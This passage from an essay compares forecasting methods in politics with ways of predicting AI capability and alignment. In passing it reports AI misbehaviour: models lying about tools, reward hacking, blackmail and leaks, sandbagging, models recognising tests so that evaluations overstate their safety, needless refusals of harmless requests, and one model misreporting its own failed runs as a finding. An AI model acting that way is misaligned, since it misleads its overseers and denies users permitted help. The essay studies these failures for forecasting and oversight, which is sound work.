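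Because the clinicians and the formulas had the same information, these studies test only how well people combine it. A clinician who loses to a formula may still have collected the facts that made the formula work. The usual advice is therefore to let people choose what to measure and let a formula weight the measurements. Meehl's results are a reason to distrust an evaluator's overall impression of a model, but not to skip the tests and interviews that impression is based on.

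Formulas need data, however. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock describe world politics as "algorithm-unfriendly" because much of the evidence is hard to quantify and suitable reference classes are hard to find. A hospital can collect records on thousands of similar patients, whereas Syria's civil war happened once. AI evaluators are closer to the hospital in one respect, since they can run the same model thousands of times. This lets them build a formula from one case, which a country specialist usually can't do.

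Tetlock's experts also did worse than formulas. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes the average expert as slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. According to Collins's review of the book, more sophisticated models, which predict a variable from its own past values and those of other variables, did far better than the experts. A rule that continues a country's recent trend uses only that country's history, though these results are often taken as evidence for comparison across countries. Anyone who knew the country could have applied the rule, so the specialists' mistake was partly to ignore evidence they already had.

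Graefe (2018), in *Predicting elections*, collected 452 forecasts of the popular vote in the four US presidential elections from 2004 to 2016. The forecasts came from 36 experts, most of them political scientists. Graefe compared each one with a polling average from the same day and with the average forecast of five published models. These models were based on earlier elections and used "fundamentals", such as the state of the economy and how long the president's party had been in power.

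| Forecast | Main source of information | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Polling average | Voters in this election | 1.5 |
| Typical expert | Whatever the expert chose to use | 1.6 |
| Fundamentals | Patterns across earlier elections | 3.2 |
| Average of polls and expert | Both of these sources | 1.4 |
| Average of polls, expert and fundamentals | All three sources | 1.2 |

The experts had some useful knowledge that was not in the polls. They adjusted the polling figure in the right direction in 62% of cases, but sometimes so far that they ended up further from the result than the polls, and 56% of their forecasts were less accurate than the polls. They would have done better to make smaller adjustments, or to let a formula average their view with the polls.

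Experts ought to do well in this setting, because earlier research had suggested that expertise is most useful when forecasters get good feedback and know the situation well. A US presidential election has a clear result on a known date, and political scientists have studied these elections for decades. But feedback that comes only once every four years may be too rare to learn much from, and some of Graefe's experts took part in only one election.

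Forecasts from polls and from fundamentals both use formulas, so comparing them is more a test of the source of data. Polls of the election being forecast had less than half the error of patterns from earlier elections. But polls have an unusual advantage, because in a poll a sample of voters does nearly what the forecaster wants to predict. OpenAI's simulation is similar, since it samples a new model's replies to real conversations. A specialist's knowledge of a candidate's career, or of how a developer trained a model, is less direct evidence.

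Adding the fundamentals still reduced the average error to 1.2 points. This fits the argument for combining a strong method with a weaker one that makes different errors. The fundamentals overestimated the Republican vote in all four elections, while the polls and experts overestimated the Democratic vote in 2004 and 2016, so the errors partly cancelled in those two years. Those were the only elections where the three-way average beat both the polls and the typical expert. The gain therefore depended on two elections and might not appear in the next four.

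IARPA tested combinations on a larger scale in 2019. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that gave 547 online workers charts of historical data and, in some groups, forecasts from statistical models. It then combined the workers' answers with the models' forecasts. A control group of 538 had neither charts nor model forecasts. Over 398 questions, the best version of the system had a Brier score of 0.307, against 0.340 for the best combination of the control group's forecasts, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. IARPA reports this as a 10% gain over the best human-only systems.

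Little of that gain came from adding the models' forecasts at the end. When Benjamin and colleagues applied their averaging formula to the forecasts of both groups of people, without the models, they got 97% of the improvement. Most of the improvement seems to have come from pooling about twice as many people and weighting them well. The models may also have helped indirectly, since some of these people had seen the models' forecasts. Among the most accurate quarter of workers, those who saw model forecasts did somewhat better than those who saw only historical data.

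The models worked best on questions with a long series of numbers to continue, such as an interest rate. About 45% of questions had one. On the others, the models either covered very few questions or did poorly, and people had to supply most of the forecast. The workers weren't specialists, so this doesn't test specialist knowledge, but it does suggest that judgement is hardest to replace on questions without such a series.

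### Do AI evaluators get useful feedback?

AI researchers also face questions without a long series of past results. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow task, writing insecure computer code, could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Once such a result is public, it is easy to think of reasons for it. Only predictions written down beforehand can show whether people who understand models well would have expected it, and researchers seldom publish any.

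There is better evidence that information about the particular model can help. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on a set of test questions before the narrow training. From that activity, they could predict how well aligned the answers to individual questions would be afterwards. The models' average alignment scores usually changed, so assuming no change would have missed the shift.

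Here a formula combines the case data, as in OpenAI's simulation, and the result supports the view that the model itself contains useful clues. It doesn't show that a researcher could have used those clues unaided, or that anyone would have known to look for harmful answers after training on code. technicalities and colleagues suspect that expertise helps forecasters more in machine learning than in politics, because they have to understand a subject such as scaling laws before predicting what comes next. They gave only 40% confidence to that part of their conclusions.

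Expertise should become more reliable when evaluators can check their predictions. The prediction exercise that Chan proposed lets them do this for test results. They can get the answers the same day and repeat the exercise often enough to measure skill. Suppose an evaluator's yes-or-no predictions are right 80% of the time, while people who know only basic facts about the model would be right 65% of the time. Over n predictions, the standard error of the evaluator's success rate is √(0.8 × 0.2/n), so the 15-point difference is twice the standard error when n is about 28. OpenAI forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, so two exercises of that size might be enough. The evaluator would need more if the behaviours tend to rise and fall together.

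Feedback about real use is much harder to get. Developers hold the data, and a change in their methods can make an old forecast impossible to score, as with GPT-5.5. Embedded evaluators who forecast how a model will behave after release may leave before the results are known, and they will learn them only if the developer tells them.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence agencies don't track the accuracy of their own forecasts. Reports without numbers are especially hard to score later. Researchers in the United States asked readers to estimate the probabilities that such reports implied, but *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* objects that the readers' answers closely followed their own opinions. A verdict that a model has "a lying problem"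 would be hard to score for the same reason. To learn from it, an evaluator has to add a rate, a date and a way of measuring the outcome.

Evaluators can also change the outcome they predict. Mandel and Barnes contrast intelligence analysts, who don't make policy, with doctors, who may never question a gloomy forecast if the patient recovers after treatment. Evaluators are often in the doctor's position. If they warn that a model will deceive users and the developer retrains it, low rates of deception after release don't show whether the warning was right. The developer could keep the original version and run it on a sample of later conversations, which would at least simulate how it would have behaved.

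Familiarity is the hardest condition to meet. A senior Canadian analyst could spend years watching the same countries, but developers often replace an AI model within months, and ChatGPT is only four years old. An evaluator with four years of experience has worked on a succession of models, and that experience helps with a new model only to the extent that it resembles the earlier ones.

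## Do statistical regularities hold when conditions change?

Statistical models depend on new cases resembling old ones as much as an evaluator's experience does. They can fail after a structural break, a change in conditions that ends an old statistical relationship. A generalist can reasonably hope that a pattern found in 150 countries will outlast a specialist's impressions of one country. The Political Instability Task Force's model, which Goldstone wanted to run alongside specialists' assessments, is a good test of this because other researchers revisited it years later.

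### How the instability model works

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, set out to identify stable countries that would become unstable two years later. The team included Robert Bates, the critic of area studies. They built the model in four steps:

1. Define instability. The team counted civil wars, genocides and political mass killings, and abrupt regime changes such as a coup against an elected government or the collapse of a state. It found these events partly in existing databases and partly by consulting area experts. There were 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, and 117 of them had reliable data from two years before they began.
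2. Match each onset with stable cases. Suppose a country in sub-Saharan Africa became unstable in 1969. The team picked three countries at random from the same region that had been stable from at least 1965 to 1971, then compared all four using data from 1967. This produced 351 stable country-years, each an observation of one country in one year. The team drew three such sets to check that the results didn't depend on which countries it had picked.
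3. Choose the variables. The team tried many, some from earlier research and some that experts suggested, and kept four: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and state-led discrimination against a minority.
4. Choose a cut-off. The model ranks country-years by risk, and the team predicted instability for those above a certain score. It set that score so that the model was about equally accurate for countries that became unstable and countries that didn't.

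The model correctly classified 81.7% of the onsets of instability and about 82% of the stable cases. Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability were highest for partial democracies with factionalism, meaning polarised, winner-take-all politics. They were about 37 times the odds for full autocracies with the same values on the other variables.

Goldstone and colleagues found that one simple model worked for both civil wars and regime changes, though they had expected to need complicated models, and different ones for different kinds of crisis. Neural networks did not predict substantially better. Ethnic diversity and dependence on oil, which other researchers had linked to conflict, added nothing significant. The result came close to Przeworski and Teune's ideal of replacing countries' names with variables, though the version for ranking countries still needed a separate term for each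 region.

### What 80% accuracy means for rare events

Onsets made up a quarter of each matched sample but only 1.9% of all country-years, so a warning is much less likely to be correct across all country-years than in the matched samples. Out of 1,000 country-years from the full set, about 19 would have an onset. A model that correctly classifies 80% of onsets and 80% of stable country-years would flag about 15 of those 19, along with about 196 of the 981 stable ones. Only 15 of the 211 flagged country-years, or about 7%, would have an onset.

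The team's own forecasting exercise produced almost exactly the same result. The team estimated the model from data up to 1994 and used countries' 1993 figures to rank their risk for 1995. They then moved forward a year at a time until 2004, updating the estimates and flagging the riskiest fifth of countries each year.

| | Instability began | Country stayed stable | Share with an onset |
|---|---|---|---|
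| Flagged | 18 | 233 | 7.2% |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 | 0.3% |

A flagged country was about 24 times as likely to become unstable as one that was not flagged. That is very useful for deciding which countries to watch, but 93% of the warnings would be false alarms. Even in the riskiest tenth, only about 11% of country-years had an onset of instability, compared with 87% in the matched samples.

The same arithmetic applies when evaluators look for rare behaviour in AI models. GPT-5.2 lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. A hypothetical grader that was 99% accurate on both honest and dishonest replies would flag about 1,064 of every 100,000, but only about 64 of the flagged replies (6%) would be dishonest.

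### The model's decline

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power varied a lot over time. It peaked between 1995 and 2004, the decade the original team had used for its forecasting exercise, and was relatively poor in more recent years, only partly because of the Arab uprisings of 2011. The researchers found similar problems with attempts to predict nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

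Part of the decline may simply reflect how the team built the model. It hid later data when it estimated the variables' weights, but it had already used data that ran to 2003 to choose the four variables and define its regime categories. A variable that happened to work well in the 1990s was therefore more likely to be included. The cleanest test came from four onsets that the team added to its data after developing the model. The model had put three of them in the riskiest fifth, which is encouraging but proves little. Ruan and colleagues kept later data from influencing their equations for AI capability by publishing the equations first and then waiting for new models to come out.

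The kind of change also matters. Suppose a model is 80% accurate both for country-years with a crisis onset and for those without. If onsets become rarer, falling from 1.9% to 1.0% of country-years, the share of flagged country-years with an onset falls from 7.2% to 3.9%. If onsets stay as common but the model's accuracy drops to 70%, the share falls to 4.3%. Someone who looked only at this share would see nearly the same deterioration in both cases. In the first case, the model still ranks countries as well as before, and the forecaster only has to lower the stated probabilities. In the second, the relationship itself has weakened, and adjusting the probabilities won't restore the lost discrimination.

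A break in a statistical regularity is slow to detect when the events are rare. If the share of onsets it catches fell from 80% to 60%, the model would catch about 12 of the next 20 instead of 16, a difference of only slightly more than two standard errors. At the 1995–2004 rate of two onsets a year, those 20 onsets would take a decade to occur.

### What specialists missed in 2011

Close study doesn't always help specialists notice changing conditions sooner. In *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring* (2011), Gregory Gause admitted that the Arab revolts had surprised nearly all academic experts on the region. Gause had argued in 2005 that Washington's authoritarian allies there were stable bets for the future, and now called that judgement "spectacularly wrong".

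The specialists' mistakes came from things they knew. Arab governments had survived for about four decades, and researchers had focused on explaining why. They assumed armies would never break with rulers, partly because no recent event had given them a reason to study the armies closely. Many expected economic reform to win governments new supporters, but in Egypt and Tunisia it enriched a small circle close to the presidents and angered nearly everyone else. They also thought a shared Arab political identity had faded, but protests spread from Tunisia across the region within weeks.

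An article on Good Authority, a political science website, calls this criticism "difficult to sustain" because the field had also produced a good deal of work on protest, civil society and new media. That is a fair defence of the research, but it isn't evidence of good forecasting, since a scholar can study protest movements for years without expecting them to bring down a president.

The specialists and the Task Force's model made much the same mistake. The 2011 uprisings happened in autocracies, and the model gives full autocracies the lowest risk of any regime type. Its measure of trouble in neighbouring countries counts armed conflicts, so it would have missed mostly peaceful protests next door. Goldstone's argument for combining specialists with a model depends on the two making different errors. Here both had drawn on the same forty years of stability, so averaging their forecasts would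 have helped very little.

Contagion is a further problem. Statistical models usually treat countries as independent after controlling for the variables, but Tunisians' success encouraged people elsewhere to revolt. When one event sets off several others, a forecaster who is wrong about the first will probably be wrong about the rest.

### Competing with "no change"

Forecasters can avoid the weaknesses of the Task Force's exercise by predicting events that haven't happened yet. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) describes a competition of this kind run by the Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a conflict forecasting project. Fifteen international teams predicted how deaths in conflicts involving a state would change across Africa each month from October 2020 to March 2021. Some forecast for whole countries and others for small squares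 on a map.

The no-change baseline was difficult to beat, and the results depended on the scoring rule. Some models beat it when the organisers scored forecasts by squared error. The organisers also used a measure based on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, with a penalty for getting the direction wrong. On that measure, the baseline beat every model that forecast for whole countries.

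Suppose, for example, that deaths stay the same in 90 of 100 countries and rise by 10 in each of the others. A model can't predict which countries will be affected, so it forecasts a rise of 1 in every country, which is correct on average.

| Forecast | Average distance from the outcome | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.0 | 10 |
| A rise of 1 everywhere | 1.8 | 9 |

Squaring the errors gives large misses much more weight, which favours a model that gets the direction of change right even if it misjudges the size. Simple distance favours a model that is accurate in the many cases where little happens. The judges ignored simple distance when choosing winners because it would have rewarded models for predicting that almost nothing would happen. That was sensible for a competition about escalation, but it means the claim to have beaten the baseline holds only for squared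 error. A later competition asked teams to state how uncertain they were as well as giving a single number.

The models did best in places with a history of violence. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that conflicts tend to recur and to cluster in space, and that models capturing these tendencies did particularly well, even with few other variables. Most models were better at predicting rises in deaths than falls. But nearly all of them missed the violence that spread into Tanzania from Mozambique in October 2020, and country forecasts got worse in the month when fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region escalated sharply. The models could often predict how an existing conflict would develop, but seldom where a new one would start. PRIO expects a limit to how well any model can predict conflict.

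Better technique may not raise that ceiling much. In 2012 the Task Force reported on its own tournament, which compared several statistical techniques for forecasting political change up to two years ahead. According to Jay Ulfelder's summary, quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Forecasting Political Instability* (2012), most of the techniques gave similar forecasts when their users knew the theory and the data equally well. Knowing the subject and the data better did improve accuracy. The forecasts generally separated high-risk countries from low-risk ones well, but none was very precise.

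This finding qualifies the claim by Ulfelder, a forecaster, that deep knowledge of specific cases is overrated. The knowledge that helped was about political instability and how researchers measure it, which someone can have without being an expert on any one country. It should also help when conditions change, because a person who knows how coders decide that a country has "factionalism" can more easily notice when the label no longer means what it did.

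### A trend line for AI

A graph from the nonprofit METR shows the best-known regularity in AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours, however long the model itself needs.

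In March 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months. It noted that the pace might have increased in 2024, but the evidence for this came from only six models. By late 2026 the published trend was a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 7 if it doubled every seven months and 32 if it doubled every four. A forecaster who relied on the seven-month trend would have correctly predicted exponential growth but underestimated the horizon by a factor of more than four.

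METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress remained exponential on some kinds of task, but models were weaker where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. A trend line that holds for work a computer can check can therefore be a poor guide to other work.

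*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. Some difference is expected because real jobs are messier than benchmark tasks. But if the gap keeps growing, forecasters can't estimate real performance by applying a fixed correction to benchmark results.

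### A break, or a late arrival?

METR reported a more specific change in November 2026, after its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that puts many benchmarks on one scale. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

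Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 are that the standard calculation understates how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Some people who had been following the trend closely did not expect this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could explain the data as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models rule out that explanation. Close study revealed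 the change in the regularity, because only someone inside the company could plot the points for those models.

The cause is harder to establish. METR tentatively estimates that AI's own contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of posts that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that the same improvement in training may have reached OpenAI first and Anthropic later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody attributed that to AI's contribution to research. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If both changes came from the same improvement, each company has sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice.

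These explanations fit the same line so far but imply different futures. If a new training method caused the change, progress should continue at its new, steady rate. If AI systems are doing more and more of the research, progress should keep accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help that would require:

- Progress comes from better algorithms as well as more computing power. To double the overall pace without extra computing power, algorithms would have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast.
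- Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so extra labour alone has a limited effect. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, warns that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress would reach superintelligence within a year. Choosing between the two explanations requires evidence about how Anthropic's research works. METR saw such evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

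A company can also fail to recognise a break. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What would count as a break in alignment?

In alignment evaluation, a structural break happens when a measurement that used to predict models' behavior stops predicting it. A sudden change in how often models misbehave is not necessarily a structural break. The rate at which ChatGPT lied about its tools tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but OpenAI's simulation predicted nearly all of the increase.

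Williams and colleagues' equation predicts failures in real use from failures on hard test prompts. If a later model learned to recognise those prompts as tests, its test failures might drop by 90% while its behaviour with real users stayed the same. The equation would then wrongly predict a large improvement, and only data from real use, or evidence that the model had recognised the tests, could reveal the error.

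In small samples, chance can make a stable correlation look as if it has changed. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks in one group of 21 models, but 0.07 in the 19 they added later. A standard test for comparing two correlations puts the difference at about 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in nine. The test also treats the models as independent, although they come from only a few developers, so the evidence for a change is even weaker.

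An evaluator can forecast better by watching for changes in the conditions that produced the regularity. Candidates include a new kind of reward in training and a move from short conversations to tasks on which a model works alone for hours. The growing use of AI systems to develop their successors is also a candidate, because a flaw in one model could then affect how the next one learns. Developers know about such changes before release, and embedded evaluators may learn of them too. Each such change is a reason to give earlier models less weight in partial pooling. If the change also makes tests less like real use, the new model's own test results deserve less trust too, and the forecast should be less certain.

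When AI progress speeds up, reference classes go out of date sooner. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic's models have improved about as much in the past year as they previously did in two years. An evaluator can limit the reference class to more recent models, but it will then contain fewer of them.

AI evaluators can test many forecasts at once, an advantage over the Task Force, which had to wait for about two crises a year. OpenAI's exercise tested forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on a single release. If most of them had been badly wrong in the same direction, that would have suggested a general change in how the model responded to tests. But the simulation predicted lying about tools well and calculator hacking badly, which suggests a problem with simulating calculator hacking in particular.

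## How far do AI systems resemble one another?

Even when conditions stay the same, patterns from earlier models only help to predict a new model's behavior if it resembles them. The weight formula for partial pooling allows for this, but models can be alike in one respect and not in another. Two models might lie equally often but in different situations, in which case one would help to predict how often the other lies, but not when. Models that misbehave at very different rates might still have the same weak points, and the earlier ones would then help to predict in which situations a new one will fail.

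### A common factor in alignment scores

The 24 models that Petrova and Burden tested misbehaved at very different rates. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 90% of the 904 scenarios, while Mistral Large 3 passed 43%. Yet the models ranked similarly on most of the 37 behaviours that the scenarios covered, such as sycophancy, deception and sabotage. About 95% of the correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive, and the average correlation was 0.54. Principal component analysis, which Ruan and colleagues applied to benchmark scores, produced one combination of behaviours that accounted for 60% of the variation and a second that accounted for only 8%.

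A common factor like this lets a forecaster test a new model on a few behaviours and predict the rest, but some predictions will be much better than others. Scores for strategic deception had a correlation of 0.96 with the factor, while scores for sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability, had a correlation of 0.23. If a new model is one standard deviation above average on the factor, the best forecast of its deception score is 0.96 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of 0.27. The best forecast of its sandbagging score is 0.23 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of 0.97, so the factor adds almost nothing to the forecast. However, nearly every model scored close to the maximum on sandbagging, so the average was already a good guess.

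Petrova and Burden also grouped the behaviours into six categories. Fourteen of the 24 models, including the best three, did worst on robustness, which covers resistance to jailbreaks and similar attacks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.03 out of 5 on robustness and 4.88 on safety. Lower-ranked models typically did worst at avoiding manipulation of users. Someone who knew roughly how well a new model behaved overall could therefore make a reasonable guess at its weakest category.

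The reason for the factor is less clear. Its correlation with general capability was 0.72 across the 19 models that had a capability score, so capability could account for about half of it. Wang and colleagues found the opposite relationship for blackmail and leaks, so the choice of behaviours probably matters a lot. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that developers may train for all these behaviours together, in which case the factor would partly measure each developer's effort. A developer that worked hard on honesty but neglected the other behaviours wouldn't fit the pattern.

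The method may also have strengthened the correlations. One AI judge graded every conversation on the same five-point scale, so any bias it had for or against certain models would have raised or lowered all their scores together. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* reports much weaker correlations, which is another reason for caution. The exact structure of the factor is also uncertain because the study covered fewer models than behaviours.

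### Shared mistakes

Models could have similar scores and still get different questions wrong. To find out whether they do, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA, short for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement". Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. CAPA corrects for this as follows:

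1. Work out how often two unrelated models would agree. Suppose each answers 80% of four-option questions correctly. Both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions. Both will be wrong on 4%, and a third of the time they will pick the same wrong option, which adds 1.3%. The expected agreement is about 65%.
2. Measure how often they really agree. CAPA uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so a near tie between two options doesn't count as a firm choice. Say the result is 80%.
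3. Divide the extra agreement by the most that was possible: (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42.

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models with the same accuracy would, and a score of 1 means they agree completely.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard, using two broad collections of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend also held within individual subjects, and question difficulty explained little of it. It was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that using another architecture, such as Mamba, might not make models' mistakes more varied.

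Capable models from other developers have become a better guide for forecasters who want to know which questions a new model will get wrong. The same resemblance is a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another, as alignment evaluators routinely do when they use a model as a judge, because the checker may miss mistakes it would make itself.

Goel and colleagues had nine such judges mark the written answers of 39 other models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because more accurate models also resembled the judges more, but the relationship remained after adjusting for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the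 time, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee fairness. Petrova and Burden's judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude models took the top two places in their ranking. They found negligible favouritism towards Claude, and the judge's scores correlated strongly with those of human raters (0.84). But the judge and the raters often gave different reasons for similar scores, especially when they described what a model had done wrong.

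The CAPA results cover multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning on models from early 2025 or before. Every developer trains its models to find the right answers to such questions. Many of the choices that interest alignment evaluators have no agreed answer, so there is less reason to expect models to converge on one.

### Differences in character

In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond when values conflict. A model specification is a developer's written account of how its models should behave, and its principles can conflict. Zhang and colleagues started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. One request was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural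 customers less than rich urban ones. Claude Opus 4's answer strongly favored fairness, while GPT-4.1's stressed profit.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. The team scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 of the requests. On more than 70,000, the differences were much larger, with some models favouring a value that others opposed.

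When the models disagreed sharply, Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI's models to efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok to emotional depth. Claude models refused up to seven times as often as others, usually with an explanation and an alternative, while OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to refuse outright. Knowing only a model's developer would have helped a forecaster predict these differences. It would have helped much less with values such as business effectiveness and social equity, where the differences between models did not follow company lines.

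The character of a developer's models can also change from one model to the next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered differently from at least nine of the other eleven models, partly because it refused harmless requests. Later Claude models refused such requests much less often, so predictions based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have overestimated their refusals.

The study establishes that large differences exist between models, but it gives little evidence of how often users meet them. The 70,000 requests make up nearly a quarter of the total, but that share doesn't carry over to ordinary conversations, because Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to force a hard choice. They also drew the values from Claude's own conversations and mostly used Claude models as judges. When three models from different companies judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification, they agreed only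 moderately.

It also offers a way to tell when other models are a poor guide. All twelve models refused more often when a request involved a risk of child grooming, so a forecaster could have been fairly confident that a thirteenth would too. Where the twelve split, their average would have been nearly useless for predicting the next model's answer. An evaluator can run each scenario on several existing models and give their behavior less weight the more they vary. On requests that divided the models sharply, the five OpenAI models tested were also 5 to 13 times as likely to all break OpenAI's specification. Many of these cases involved contradictions or ambiguities in the specification.

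### Models with nearly equal scores

Overall capability scores can hide differences of this kind too. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On mathematics, Astra set a record with 170. On software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167.

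Epoch has also given models its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, marked the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of them on average. The two had also roughly tied on the index, so it was a good guide here. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested their successors. The new models also roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. A forecaster relying on the index and the previous month's result would have expected another tie.

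The gap could partly be luck. October's test had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a model that scored 0% instead of 80% on one task would lose 7 points from its average. The result also depends on the kind of work tested. GPT-6.2 Astra is weak at software engineering, but it came first on GDPx, a benchmark run by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis with 206 tasks in 11 fields including chip design, law and biology (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Neither model is better at all real work, so a forecaster has to know which kind a user has in mind.

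Some failures are too specific for any index to capture. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An evaluator would be unlikely to predict this error from a score of 166, but a researcher could spot it in the transcript.

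Adding a second test that usually correlates with the outcome of interest may improve predictions, but relying on it assumes that the two are related in the same way in every model. Matteo Boglioni, Andrea Sgobbi and colleagues checked that assumption for tests of generalisation, which measure how well a model handles data unlike its training data. They trained models from two families, OLMo2 and OPT, further on one task and tested them on several unfamiliar datasets during this training. After adjusting for performance on familiar data, they examined whether a model's performance on one unfamiliar dataset rose with its performance on another. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, performance on the same two datasets could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another.

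This doesn't contradict Petrova and Burden's common factor, because they compared finished models with one another, whereas Boglioni and colleagues followed each model through its own training. Similarly, richer countries might have fewer coups even if rapid growth made a coup more likely in some of them. So a developer that retrains a model to make it more honest can't infer from a correlation across other companies' models whether the retraining will also make its own model less manipulative, and has to test that directly. The models Boglioni and colleagues studied were fairly small and old, with at most 30 billion parameters, so the instability may be smaller in current ones.

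### Predicting the average and the exception

A study of school mathematics in 15 languages gives the clearest measurement of how much we can learn about one model from others. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 word problems as templates in each language, from English and Chinese to Icelandic and Marathi. They filled each template with 20 sets of names, numbers and other details, making 30,000 questions. The arithmetic was the same in every language, so if a model did worse in Marathi, the difference was due to the language.

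Enevoldsen and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to the results of open AI models of many sizes. It separated how hard a language is for the typical model from how weak a particular model is in that language. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of the problems right, and the typical model scores 10 points lower than usual in Marathi. The forecast is then 70%. If the model actually scores 60%, the remaining 10-point shortfall is specific to that model in Marathi. Statisticians call this the model-by-language effect.

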